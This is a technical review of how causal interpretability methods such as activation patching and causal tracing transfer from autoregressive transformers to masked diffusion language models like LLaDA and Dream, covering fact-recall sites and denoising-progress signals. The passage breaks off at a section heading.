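# Causal interpretability of diffusion language models: which methods transfer from autoregressive transformers

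## What do these models compute, and what do causal methods assume?

A diffusion language model generates text by refining a whole passage in several steps. An autoregressive model, the kind behind most chatbots, writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, predicting each from the tokens to its left. In masked diffusion, the passage begins as a row of identical placeholder tokens called masks, and the model replaces them with text until none remain. Both diffusion and autoregressive models usually use the transformer, a neural network architecture.

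Causal interpretability studies what the internal parts of a network do by altering them and measuring how the output changes. Researchers developed most of its methods on autoregressive transformers, and some may not transfer to masked diffusion models because they rely on properties of left-to-right generation that those models lack.

### Training by masking

The plainest version of the recipe comes from Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, who used it to train the model LLaDA. To make a training example they take a clean text $x_0$, draw a number $t$ at random between 0 and 1, and replace each token with a mask with probability $t$, independently of the others. The network receives the partly masked text $x_t$ and outputs, for every masked position at once, a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The loss on one such example is

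$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in S} -\ln p(w_i \mid x_t)$$

where $S$ is the set of masked positions and $w_i$ is the token that stood at position $i$ in $x_0$. Training minimises the average of this quantity over texts, values of $t$ and random maskings. Visible tokens contribute nothing to the loss.

The factor $1/t$ gives lightly and heavily masked texts about the same total weight in the loss. In a text of 1,000 tokens, $t = 0.1$ masks about 100 tokens with a weight of 10 each, and $t = 0.9$ masks about 900 with a weight of 1.11 each, so the total is about 1,000 either way. Each masked token therefore counts nine times as much at $t = 0.1$ as at $t = 0.9$. With this weighting, the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, which makes LLaDA a proper generative model. Older masked language models such as BERT mask a fixed share of every text, whereas LLaDA trains on texts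 with anywhere from almost none to almost all of their tokens masked, and generation passes through that whole range.

The network has no input that indicates how far denoising has advanced. In principle none is needed, because the correct distribution for a masked position depends only on the visible tokens. This is convenient for causal work because the same weights compute the same function at every denoising step, so without an intervention any difference between two steps must come from the input. *Subliminal Clocks* (Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of response positions already filled as an external measure of progress.

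LLaDA also drops the causal mask, which in autoregressive transformers prevents each position from attending to positions on its right. (This mask is unrelated to mask tokens or causal inference.) Every position in LLaDA can attend to every other, so LLaDA cannot use the standard cache of past attention keys and values. That cache works in autoregressive models because a token's internal vectors never change once the model has computed them. In LLaDA, any newly filled position can change these vectors, so the model must recompute all of them at each pass.

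For instruction tuning, Nie and colleagues leave the prompt intact and mask only the response. Generation has the same layout, with a complete prompt followed by masks.

### The generation loop

The user sets the response length and the number of denoising steps beforehand. The sampler appends one mask to the prompt for each response token. At each step, the network predicts all masked positions simultaneously, and the sampler keeps some predictions and re-masks the rest. A step from time $t$ to an earlier time $s$ re-masks a share $s/t$ of the predictions on average, so at $s = 0$ the sampler keeps everything. In theory, it should choose which predictions to keep at random, but in practice it usually keeps the most confident ones, where confidence is the probability of the top candidate at that position. The sampler doesn't change a token in later steps once it has kept it.

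In this example, a model fills two masks after the prompt "The capital of Malaysia is" in two steps. We assume that "Kuala" and "Lumpur" are one token each, and write □ for a mask. The probabilities are invented.

| Step | Input | First answer position | Second answer position | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The capital of Malaysia is □ □ | "Kuala" 0.60 | "Lumpur" 0.62 | "Lumpur" |
| 2 | The capital of Malaysia is □ Lumpur | "Kuala" 0.95 | already filled | "Kuala" |

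The sampler commits "Lumpur" before "Kuala" because its probability is two percentage points higher. It discards the first guess at "Kuala", although it was right, and the network predicts that position again with "Lumpur" as part of its input. Committing both words in step 1 would have saved a pass without causing an error here. Doing so is riskier where several answers fit, because tokens in the same pass are chosen independently and can clash. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) also describes this weakness.

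The rule for choosing positions can greatly change a model's score, even when the weights stay the same. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the instruction-tuned LLaDA scored 72.0% when the sampler kept random positions and 12.9% when it kept the most confident ones across the whole response. Nie and colleagues attribute the drop to end-of-text tokens, which were so common as padding in the tuning data that the confidence rule filled the response with them. The score rose to 73.8% when they generated the response from left to right in blocks of 32 tokens and applied the confidence rule only within each block. In the untuned base model, the confidence rule raised the score from 52.3% to 64.7%.

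### LLaDA, Dream and DiffuLLaMA

Most of the interpretability work uses three model families with different origins. Nie and colleagues trained one of them, LLaDA, from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. It has 8 billion parameters in 32 layers and performs about as well as LLaMA-3-8B, an autoregressive model of the same size and depth.

In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model, and continued training on 580 billion tokens with a masked objective. They made the loss weight for each masked position depend on how many visible tokens surround it and how near they are, instead of on $t$ alone. As in Qwen2.5, the vector at position $i$ yields the prediction for position $i+1$, so Dream predicts a masked token from the vector one place to the left of the mask. LLaDA predicts it from the vector at the mask itself. Patching activations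 at "the answer position" therefore requires knowing which of these two positions is meant.

DiffuLLaMA is an earlier conversion of the same sort, made from LLaMA-2-7B. A smaller model in the same family, DiffuGPT, was made from GPT-2. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines individual components of DiffuLLaMA and Dream.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, pair each diffusion model with an autoregressive counterpart: LLaDA with LLaMA-3-8B, Dream with Qwen2.5-7B, and DiffuLLaMA with LLaMA-2-7B. Dream was initialized from Qwen's weights, so if the two recall facts in the same layers, Dream may simply have inherited that arrangement. LLaDA was trained from scratch, so a similarity between it and LLaMA-3 would be better evidence that diffusion and autoregressive training both lead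 to fact recall in similar layers. A difference between them would be harder to interpret, because their training data also differ (2.3 trillion tokens for LLaDA, 15 trillion for LLaMA-3).

*LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) introduced iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter successor to LLaDA that was also trained from scratch. Google DeepMind made the open-weight DiffusionGemma from an autoregressive Gemma 4 model with 25.2 billion parameters. DiffusionGemma corrupts text with random tokens instead of masks, so methods that depend on knowing which positions are still empty would need further changes.

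### Patching and tracing

Inside a transformer, each position carries a vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds two contributions. For position $i$ and layer $l$,

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The term $a_i^{(l)}$ is the output of the attention layer, the only part of the network that moves information between positions. The term $m_i^{(l)}$ is the output of the MLP, a small two-layer network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into token probabilities. The equation holds for both kinds of model, but the input to attention differs. Attention at position $i$ uses the vectors at positions 1 to $i$ in an autoregressive model and the vectors at all positions in a masked diffusion model.

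Activation patching copies one of these internal vectors from one run into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three forward passes. The first runs the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations. The second runs it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted run but overwrites one activation with its stored clean value. If the model now predicts "Paris", that activation carried something that matters for the answer. Repeating the third pass for every layer and position shows which sites affect the answer.

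Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the behaviour needs them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can give different results. If the output requires both component A and component B, restoring only one does not recover the output, but corrupting either one breaks it. They call the clean-to-corrupted direction "denoising", an established term unrelated to the denoising steps of a diffusion model; "restoring" avoids confusion.

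Causal tracing is the version that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied to facts. Their clean run processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". For the corrupted run they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", at three times the normal spread of such vectors, and the probability of "Seattle" falls. The restored run keeps the noise but puts back one clean vector at one position and layer, after which the computation continues undisturbed. The indirect effect of that vector is the rise in the probability of the answer over the corrupted run. Models differ widely in how far the noise pushes the answer down, so Park and Jo divide by the total drop:

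$$\text{normalised indirect effect} = \frac{r-d}{c-d}$$

where $c$ is the probability of the correct answer in the clean run, $d$ its probability in the corrupted (damaged) run and $r$ its probability in the restored run. Suppose that $c$ is 0.60, $d$ is 0.05 and $r$ is 0.38. The effect is $(0.38-0.05)/(0.60-0.05) = 0.33/0.55 = 0.60$: one vector brings back 60% of what the noise took away.

If restoring one site recovers 60% of the lost probability, the other sites' effects aren't limited to the remaining 40%. A restored vector at layer 15 contains the clean contributions of earlier layers, so the effects of different sites overlap and can sum to far more than 1. The ratio is also unreliable when its denominator, the difference between the clean and corrupted probabilities, is small. For example, if the clean probability is 0.07 and the corrupted one is 0.05, a restored probability of 0.06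 gives an effect of 0.50, although the answer's probability rose by only one percentage point. Averages over many facts can hide such cases, which matters when one model assigns lower probabilities to the correct answers than another.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL, an autoregressive model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring activations in either of two regions raised it again. One region was the last layers at the final token of the prompt, where an effect is expected because the model produces its prediction there. The other was the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where restoring the single best residual-stream vector recovered 8.7 points. At that site, the MLP layers accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. When they also froze the MLP outputs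 at the last subject token in their corrupted state, restoring the residual stream in the lowest layers no longer had an effect. They interpret these results as showing that MLP layers in the middle of the network look up what the model has learned about the subject, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. Based on this interpretation, their editing method ROME changes a fact by altering one MLP layer at this site.

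How sharply the effect is localized depends partly on the noise. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with another real one instead of adding noise to it, the clear peak near layer 16 of GPT-2 XL nearly disappeared. Peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. They suspect that heavy noise gives the later layers inputs unlike any in training, though they do not call the original result an illusion. Park and Jo use the same noise on diffusion models, so the same doubt applies to their maps.

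### What iterative unmasking removes

A single denoising step is an ordinary forward pass, and patching works in it as in any other. The difficulties come from everything around the pass. Causal tracing in its original form takes four things for granted:

1. Earlier positions cannot see later ones.
2. One pass yields one token.
3. The experimenter can fix the readout position in advance.
4. The order of generation is known.

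None of these holds under iterative unmasking.

In GPT-2, the vectors at "The Space Needle" are the same whatever text follows. The causal mask also makes the last subject token the first position where the whole name is available, since the vector at "Space" can contain nothing about "Needle". With bidirectional attention, every token of the name can attend to all the others, which removes that reason to expect recall at the last one. Recall may still happen there, and the next section covers the evidence. Park and Jo point out that the masks after the prompt can also change the subject's vectors, so the number of masks is part of the experimental condition. That number may have little effect on the finished text. LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K stayed between 73.8% and 75.3% when Nie and colleagues varied the response length from 256 to 1,024 tokens. But equal accuracy does not imply equal activations,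 and a clean vector stored from a run with one mask is the wrong one to restore in a run with thirty.

An autoregressive pass ends in one distribution for the next token, so it directly gives the probability of a one-token answer. For longer answers, the probabilities multiply from left to right. A diffusion pass gives a separate distribution for each masked position. In the Malaysian example, multiplying the two probabilities from step 1 gives $0.60 \times 0.62 = 0.37$, while following the sampler's path gives $0.62 \times 0.95 = 0.59$. The first calculation treats the two words as independent, which they are not, so a patch could change one figure and barely change the other. Nie and colleagues had the same problem in benchmarking. One pass was enough to score a one-token answer, but they averaged over 128 random maskings to get stable likelihoods for longer ones.

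It is also less obvious where to read the answer. A factual prompt for GPT-2 stops just before the answer, so the experimenter reads the prediction at the last token. Park and Jo adapt this by reading the first token of the answer at the first appended mask, which suits prompts that the answer completes directly. But a model with a longer response to fill might write "It is Kuala Lumpur", which puts the answer two positions later, and an intervention might shift it. A position also stops being a valid place to read the answer once the sampler fills it, because the network's output there no longer affects generation and training never scored outputs at visible positions.

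Generation order causes the most trouble when tracing an effect over time. In an autoregressive model, step 5 always produces token 5, so a patched run and a clean run line up. Masked diffusion training has no preferred order; its loss is equivalent to the average loss of a model that learns to write the text in every possible order. The sampler chooses the order during the run based on the model's confidence in each prediction, so an intervention that changes those confidences can also change the order. Suppose a patch in step 1 raises "Kuala" from 0.60 to 0.65 and leaves "Lumpur" at 0.62. Neither prediction has changed, but the sampler now commits "Kuala" first, so the input to step 2 differs from that of the clean run. Any difference measured in step 2 then mixes the effect of the patch with the effect of a different visible token. The experimenter can let the run continue in its new order,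 which includes the effect of the changed inputs in the measurement, or force the later inputs to match the clean run, which excludes it.

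## Where in a single denoising pass is a fact recalled?

The sampler commits no tokens until a denoising pass ends, so generation order can't affect a causal trace within a single pass. Causal tracing therefore works on a masked diffusion model much as it does on GPT-2. Park and Jo used noise to corrupt the input, while Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) used mask tokens in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*. Both teams locate recall in the early layers at the subject's tokens. Guo and colleagues also claim that, unlike in an autoregressive model, the vectors there contain the wording of the question as well as the subject.

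### Choices in setting up a trace

Park and Jo use the same Gaussian noise as Meng and colleagues, at a strength calibrated for each model. Guo and colleagues replace the subject with masks. They argue that a masked diffusion model processes partly masked text throughout training and generation, so a masked subject is familiar input and a noisy one is not. Zhang and Nanda give some evidence that unfamiliar input matters. In GPT-2 small, noise made one attention head appear to harm performance on a task where it normally helps, and the head's usual attention pattern largely disappeared. But noise doesn't always exaggerate effects, since on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, another autoregressive model, they found more concentrated effects when they replaced tokens than when they added noise.

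Masking a word, unlike adding noise to it, raises the fraction of the sentence that is masked. In "The capital of Malaysia is □ □", two of the seven tokens are masks, and hiding "Malaysia" makes it three. If the model's internal vectors encode how much of the text is missing, as evidence in the next section suggests, then a vector copied from the clean run restores both information about Malaysia and a signal that the text is more complete. Masking an unrelated word in the clean run would equalise the counts. Replacing "Malaysia" with "Japan" would avoid the problem altogether, because the damaged sentence would be ordinary text with the same number of masks. Zhang and Nanda recommend this kind of replacement for autoregressive models, but neither diffusion study used it, and neither compared noise with masking on the same model.

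The experimenter also has to fix the number of answer masks, because attention is bidirectional and the masks can alter the subject's vectors. Park and Jo append eight masks so that the model's input resembles its input during generation, and they keep the same eight in the clean, damaged and restored runs. Guo and colleagues mask the object in a complete statement, so the number of masks equals the length of the answer.

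Park and Jo read the answer at the first mask, so to make sure it belongs there, they keep only facts for which the model's first predicted token is the whole answer. This excludes every answer longer than one token and leaves each model with its own set of facts. Of 1,209 candidates, their main comparison included 835 for LLaMA-3 and 548 for LLaDA.

Dream needs more care because its predictions are shifted by one place, so its prediction for the first mask comes from the last token of the prompt, "is" in our example. Park and Jo mention Dream's shifted training objective but do not say which vector they read. This problem affects the early site at the subject less, provided they measured the probability of the right token.

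Finally, the experimenter has to decide how many layers to restore at once. Restoring a single residual-stream vector can have a large effect, but restoring one MLP's output usually does little because it is only a small addition to that vector. Park and Jo therefore restore MLP or attention outputs in windows of ten consecutive layers, as Meng and colleagues did for GPT-2 XL. Each window covers nearly a third of LLaDA's 32 layers, so a peak reported at layer 8 gives only an approximate location. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring a window of layers together also gives more pronounced peaks than summing the effects of restoring each layer separately.

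### The same site with a weaker peak

Park and Jo traced fact recall in two matched pairs of instruction-tuned models, LLaMA-3 with LLaDA and Qwen2.5 with Dream. All four models showed strong effects at the last subject token in the early-to-middle layers, mostly from the MLPs, and at the answer position in the upper layers, mostly from attention. Meng and colleagues had found the same two sites in GPT-2 XL and attributed recall to the early one.

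The peak at the early site was much lower in the diffusion models. A model that assigns lower probability to the right answers might show a weaker effect for that reason alone, and Park and Jo found higher peaks for facts that a model gave a high probability. So they grouped the facts into bands by the probability of the right answer in the clean run and compared the models within each band. The table shows the peak recovery, as a percentage of the lost probability, for four of their nine bands.

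| Clean probability of the answer | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 71 | 21 | 84 | 34 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 78 | 14 | 77 | 35 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 68 | 20 | 74 | 46 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86 | 49 | 93 | 67 |

Across the nine bands, LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% as high as LLaMA-3's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen's. The bands match probabilities rather than facts, so a band may contain easier facts for one model than for the other. But the gap appears in every band of both pairs, which is hard to attribute to the choice of facts.

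Park and Jo found that restoring a single site recovers less in diffusion models than in autoregressive models, and they conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. This fits bidirectional attention well, since each of the three words in "The Space Needle" could support its own lookup, and restoring only "Needle" would leave the other two damaged. But they did not show which other sites account for the rest. The result could also arise because noise does more harm to a model in which every position attends to the damaged tokens, whereas in GPT-2 the words before the subject stay clean.

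Two further tests make the layer profile more believable because neither uses noise. In one, Park and Jo multiplied each MLP's output by the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which estimates how much that output contributes. In the other, they set the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero, again in windows of ten layers, and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. The gradient method's ranking of the windows had a correlation with causal tracing's ranking of 0.90 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream. For the zeroing test, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.98.

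Zhang and Nanda's doubt about noise applies only partly here, because the early-to-middle peak across layers also appears without noise. Zeroing ten MLPs is also a drastic change that the later layers never saw in training. Park and Jo zeroed them only at the last subject token, so their result doesn't show which token matters. The evidence for that comes from the original trace and the gradient method, which also gave its highest scores at the last subject token.

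The token is the less stable part of the result. Park and Jo repeated the trace on three more diffusion models: LLaDA-1.5 (LLaDA after further preference training), DiffuLLaMA, and a DiffuGPT with 355 million parameters. LLaDA-1.5 and DiffuLLaMA peaked at the last subject token. DiffuGPT peaked at the first subject token, although GPT-2 medium, the model it was converted from, peaked at the last. Without a causal mask, recall doesn't have to peak at the last subject token. But DiffuLLaMA went through the same kind of conversion as DiffuGPT, and its peak didn't move. Since the only exception is one small model, compared with several larger ones, it's too early to say what determines where the peak falls.

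### Which early layers matter in LLaDA

Guo and colleagues use facts from CounterFact, a standard collection of statements with a marked subject, relation and object. In "The capital of Malaysia is Kuala Lumpur", Malaysia is the subject, Kuala Lumpur is the object, and the relation is the wording that links them. The clean run masks only the object, and the damaged run masks the subject too. The researchers then restore clean activations at the subject's tokens and divide the resulting recovery by the total drop, as Park and Jo do.

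When they restored a ten-layer window, they found two peaks in recovery at the subject, one over layers 0 to 8 and another over layers 18 to 25. When they restored one layer at a time, almost all of the recovery disappeared. Attention at layer 0 recovered about 0.23 of the lost probability, and no individual MLP recovered more than about 0.03. They conclude that the late peak is an artefact of window restoration, because ten small, partly redundant contributions add up to what looks like a second place of recall. This peak is separate from Park and Jo's late site, which lies at the answer position.

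That argument is not enough by itself, because the early MLPs also contribute almost nothing individually. A better reason to treat the two peaks differently comes from an experiment on 550 facts in which each group of layers was restored separately. Restoring only the MLP outputs recovered 0.917 in layers 0 to 8 but 0.207 in layers 18 to 25, so the late MLPs add little even as a group.

When Guo and colleagues restored the full residual stream, the early layers recovered about as much (0.946) as the late ones (1.012). To separate the two groups, they restored one while holding the other at its damaged values. Restoring the late layers worked just as well with the early ones damaged, since a clean vector at layer 18 already contains the results of layers 0 to 17. Restoring the early layers with the late ones damaged recovered only 0.019. The fact-specific information evidently stays at the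 subject's positions until late in the network and has to pass through layers 18 to 25 to reach the answer. It is therefore fair to call the late MLP peak an artefact, but the late residual stream carries information that the model has already retrieved and needs for the answer.

A trace at the answer position is consistent with this. Across 194 facts, restoring the residual stream at the subject recovered between 0.7 and 0.9 through roughly the first 24 layers, while restoring it at the answer mask recovered almost nothing. The two recovery curves crossed between layers 25 and 28, and in the last few layers restoring the answer mask alone was enough.

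The central figures of the study concern the early group. Restoring everything in layers 0 to 8 recovered 0.936. Guo and colleagues then split the group up:

- layer-0 attention alone recovered 0.238;
- the MLPs of layers 1 to 8 alone recovered 0.781;
- both together recovered 0.943;
- the layer-0 MLP alone recovered nothing (−0.015).

They interpret this as layer-0 attention first preparing the subject's vector and the MLPs then looking up the fact. The results are consistent with that interpretation but are not stronger evidence for it than for other explanations. If each part needed the other, restoring both should recover more than the sum of the two separate effects, but the joint effect is slightly less than that sum, which is 1.019.

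Restoration is also a poor test of whether the MLPs depend on layer-0 attention. The restored MLP outputs come from a clean run in which that attention was intact, so they already include the effects of any such dependence. In the 550-fact experiment, restoring the MLP outputs of layers 0 to 8 recovered 0.917 without any attention being restored. Testing whether attention feeds the lookup requires knowing what information it carries to the subject's position.

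### The question's wording at the subject's position

Guo and colleagues studied this in layer 0 of LLaDA. They let the subject's tokens attend to only one kind of token at a time by setting their other attention connections to zero, then measured how much of the layer's effect remained. In a separate condition, they removed only the attention sink, a token that draws heavy attention whatever the text is about.

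| What the subject's tokens could attend to | Share of lost probability recovered | Share of the layer-0 attention effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.238 | 100% |
| Everything except the attention sink | 0.187 | 79% |
| Words of the relation only | 0.199 | 84% |
| Tokens of the subject only | 0.049 | 21% |
| Each token itself only | 0.008 | 3% |
| Masks only | −0.008 | 0% |

Most of the effect thus comes from subject tokens attending to the relation's wording. The 84% is a share of the layer's own effect and corresponds to about a fifth of the probability lost to the damage. It is also imprecise, because the standard error on 0.199 is 0.044, or 18 percentage points on the scale of the last column. Attending to the rest of the subject may or may not contribute, since its effect of 0.049 has a standard error of 0.035.

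The first attention layer works directly on the input vectors, and the relation's words have the same input vectors in the clean and damaged runs. The message from "capital" to the subject's position can therefore differ between the two runs only in strength, depending on whether the token at that position is "Malaysia" or a mask. Restoring the clean message brings back some of the answer, even though the message doesn't contain the name and the name is still hidden. Perhaps this works because different names weight the relation's words in characteristic ways. Or perhaps any clean message makes the masked position look more like an ordinary word, which would help whatever the subject was. Restoring a message from a run with a different subject would distinguish the two explanations.

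An experiment on Dream gives more direct evidence that the relation's wording enters the subject's vector. Guo and colleagues wrote four short statements about each of several hundred films, one each for its director, composer, screenwriter and producer. After the first layer, they took Dream's vector at the film's title in a question and looked for the statement with the most similar vector at the same title. If the vector identified only the film, this would pick the right one of the four 25% of the time.

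For questions about one film, the vector matched the right statement 54.3% of the time. Subtracting the message that layer-0 attention carried from the relation's words to the film's title lowered this to 27.1%, although the vector still identified the film every time. Subtracting a random message of the same size left the figure at 54.4%. Inserting the message from a question about a different relation raised the rate at which the vector matched that relation's statement from 14.9% to 56.4%.

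A smaller loss of the same kind appeared inside the layer-1 MLP, where the figure fell from 41.8% to 30.2%. So the relation's wording reaches the MLPs that Guo and colleagues credit with the lookup. But the experiment measures the similarity between vectors, not Dream's answer to the question.

It also suggests that layer 0 collects relation words without working out which film they belong to. When questions named two films and then asked for "the director for the former and the composer for the latter", the vector at a title matched the other film's relation slightly more often (48.0%) than its own (42.5%).

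Guo and colleagues call the resulting vector the *factual access state*. It is the residual stream at the position of the visible entity in the early layers, after layer-0 attention has added the relation's wording to it. They write it as

$$a = f(e, r, d)$$

where $e$ is the entity, $r$ is the relation as the query words it, and $d$ is the direction of the query, which records whether the visible entity is the subject or the object. On this account, two wordings of one question give the early MLPs different inputs, even though the subject and the answer are the same.

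To test the direction, they hid the subject and left the object visible, so LLaDA had to fill in "Malaysia" from "Kuala Lumpur". Across 156 facts, the object now behaved as the subject had before. Restoring its residual stream in the early layers recovered more than 0.9. Recovery peaked near 0.9 for the MLPs of layers 0 to 8 and reached about 0.45 for layer-0 attention. In the last layers, the effect shifted to the masked subject in the middle of the sentence.

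The contrast with autoregressive models depends on word order. In "Malaysia's capital is", a left-to-right model computes the vector at "Malaysia" before "capital" appears, so it can only retrieve general facts about Malaysia there and has to select the capital later. In "The capital of Malaysia is", "capital" comes first, so the vector at "Malaysia" can include it. Guo and colleagues base the contrast on the causal mask and earlier studies of autoregressive recall, and did not run the same intervention on an autoregressive model. Running it on LLaMA-3 with both word orders would show how much of the effect comes from diffusion and how much from word order.

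### How far the two traces agree

The two studies agree on the early MLPs and on the subject's tokens as a group. Guo and colleagues rely on Park and Jo's finding about the last subject token but don't test it, because their trace restores all the subject's tokens together. Restoring them together may also explain why they recover about 94% of the lost probability in LLaDA, while Park and Jo's peaks mostly lie between 14% and 49%. If several subject tokens support the lookup in parallel, restoring all of them should recover much more than restoring one. But Guo and colleagues also corrupted the input differently and used a different number of masks and different facts. Restoring the whole subject under Park and Jo's noise would show whether their peaks are weak because the lookup is spread across the subject's tokens.

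On the content of the vectors there is no conflict, because Park and Jo's trace could not have detected it. Their clean and damaged runs contain the same question. When they restore the clean vector at "Malaysia", they restore whatever it holds, whether that is the country alone or the country combined with a request for its capital. To tell these apart, one could take the vector at "Malaysia" from "Malaysia's currency is" and put it into "Malaysia's capital is". A vector that represents only the country should leave the answer unchanged, while one that includes the relation should push it towards "ringgit". The exchange of messages in Dream comes close to this test, but it stops short of the model's answer. The site can therefore be shared between the two kinds of model while the state found there differs. (Yao and colleagues make the stronger claim that the positional site disappears in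 diffusion models, which belongs with tracing across denoising steps.)

Findings on early attention partly conflict. Park and Jo report an additional early attention effect in Qwen2.5 and Dream but not in LLaMA-3 or LLaDA, whereas Guo and colleagues find that layer 0 is the only layer in LLaDA whose attention has a sizeable effect on its own. The type of corruption could explain the difference. A noised "Malaysia" token may still attend to the relation's words much as usual, so that restoring attention changes little, whereas a mask token in its place attends to them differently from the start.

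Autoregressive models vary a good deal in where they recall facts, which limits what these results can show about diffusion. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran causal tracing on 17 autoregressive models, using the same kind of noise as Park and Jo. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring the early MLPs at the last subject token had the largest effect. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, restoring early attention had a notably large effect.

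Choe and colleagues' other tests gave conflicting results for the same Qwen model. In one, they restored the subject's vector while holding one module at its damaged values, to see which module the recovery passes through. Holding the attention layer with the most concentrated effect at its damaged values reduced the recovery by 8%, while doing the same to the corresponding MLP layer reduced it by 84%. By this test, Qwen resembles the LLaMA model of similar size, where the reductions were 11% and 89%. A third test, which removed each module's output over five layers, again pointed to early attention in Qwen.

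They attribute the disagreement to other paths through attention that still work when one layer is damaged. Their results also fit a proposal by Guo and colleagues that attention gathers information early and the MLPs process it. There are exceptions within model families. GPT-2 Large relied on early attention as well as the MLPs, and removing early attention hurt recall in a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model but not in an 8-billion-parameter one.

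Early attention is weak evidence of anything specific to diffusion, because it matters in both Qwen2.5 and Dream, and Dream started from Qwen's weights. This weakens Guo and colleagues' replication on Dream, which they describe as independently trained. They found an attention effect of about 0.25 at the subject over layers 0 to 5 and a later peak at the relation's words over layers 18 to 23, with the answer mask dominating in the last layers. The early effect could be inherited from Qwen. The later one may partly reflect Dream's shifted readout, since the last word of the relation often stands just left of the mask, although the shift would not explain why the mask dominates in the last layers. LLaDA did not start from Qwen's weights, so its layer-0 result is stronger evidence.

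The lower peaks are more likely to reflect a real difference between the two kinds of training, because LLaDA and Dream have separate origins and both peak well below their autoregressive counterparts at every level of confidence.

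## How do internal states change from one denoising step to the next?

In a single-pass trace, researchers copy vectors between two runs whose inputs are identical except for the corrupted subject. Copying a vector from one denoising step to another is riskier, because the sampler has committed tokens in the meantime and fewer masks remain. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* that standard sampling passes on only the updated tokens and discards the hidden states. Suppose a researcher takes a vector from step 5 and inserts it at step 40 to test whether it contains a recalled fact. If the vector also encodes how much of the text was masked at step 5, the researcher may mistake the effect of that information for the effect of the fact.

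### A signal for denoising progress

Rulli and colleagues tested whether the internal states of LLaDA-1.5 and Dream contain information about denoising progress, measured as the share of response positions already filled. For example, a 128-token response with 32 positions filled scores 0.25. For each layer, they trained a probe, a small separate network that estimates this share from the residual-stream vector at one position. An $R^2$ of 1 means the estimates are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average. In LLaDA-1.5, the probes' $R^2$ stayed above 0.5 at every layer but was lowest in the last layers, and Dream showed a similar pattern. The probes were almost equally accurate at masked and filled positions, so a single vector at either kind of position contains information about the whole response. Linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the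 vector's entries, worked in the early and middle layers, but their $R^2$ fell to about 0 at the end of both models.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Rulli and colleagues also intervened. They divided progress into 100 bins and, for each bin and layer, averaged the vectors at all response positions over many texts. They then swapped the current bin's average for that of a target bin:

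$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (m_{\text{target}} - m_{\text{current}})$$

Here $h$ is the vector at any position in the chosen layer, and the two $m$ terms are that layer's averages for the two bins. Anything the two averages share cancels out. If a response is 20% filled and the target is 80%, the swap shifts every vector by the typical difference between those two stages, while the input keeps all its masks.

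The effects were strongest in the late layers, so the main results come from layer 29 of LLaDA-1.5 and layer 25 of Dream. Swapping in the average of a later bin made the predictions more confident and lowered their entropy (the spread of probability over candidate tokens), while swapping in the average of an earlier bin did the reverse. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and original predictions grew roughly in proportion to the distance between the bins.

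As a control, they added random vectors of the same size, drawn to match the usual variation of activations at that layer and step. These produced about half as much divergence and no consistent trend in confidence or entropy. Since even random vectors cause substantial divergence, a large divergence alone would be weak evidence that the model uses a progress signal. The predictable direction of the change in confidence is better evidence.

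Tokens fill one fifth of the averaged positions in the 20% bin and four fifths in the 80% bin, and masks fill the rest. The difference between the two averages therefore includes the difference between a typical filled position and a typical masked one. Adding the difference between the averages could raise confidence by making each masked position look filled, without changing any estimate of overall progress.

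The 100 averages lie fairly close to a straight line, with a single direction accounting for over 90% of their variance in most layers, but they bend into a parabola whose shape is much the same from layer to layer. If the averages changed only because masked positions were being filled, they would lie on a straight line between a fixed "masked" vector and a fixed "filled" one. Steering along the two main directions reproduced the full effect, whereas steering along the remaining directions at the same size had no coherent effect. The probes trained only on masked positions show that a signal about the whole response exists, but it is unclear how much of the steering effect comes from that signal. Computing separate averages for masked and filled positions would help settle this.

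The signal is also tied to particular tokens. When Rulli and colleagues steered throughout generation, LLaDA-1.5's GSM8K score fell from 84.3% to between 81.0% and 84.1%, depending on the target. Dream's score fell from 68.8% to between 51.6% and 61.5% for most targets, and to 23.1% when the target was a finished response. In that case, Dream committed end-of-text tokens early in generation and near the start of the response, then filled the rest with them. A vector copied from a late step could likewise make end-of-text tokens more probable, even if it contained no fact relevant to the question.

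### The mask fraction in small models

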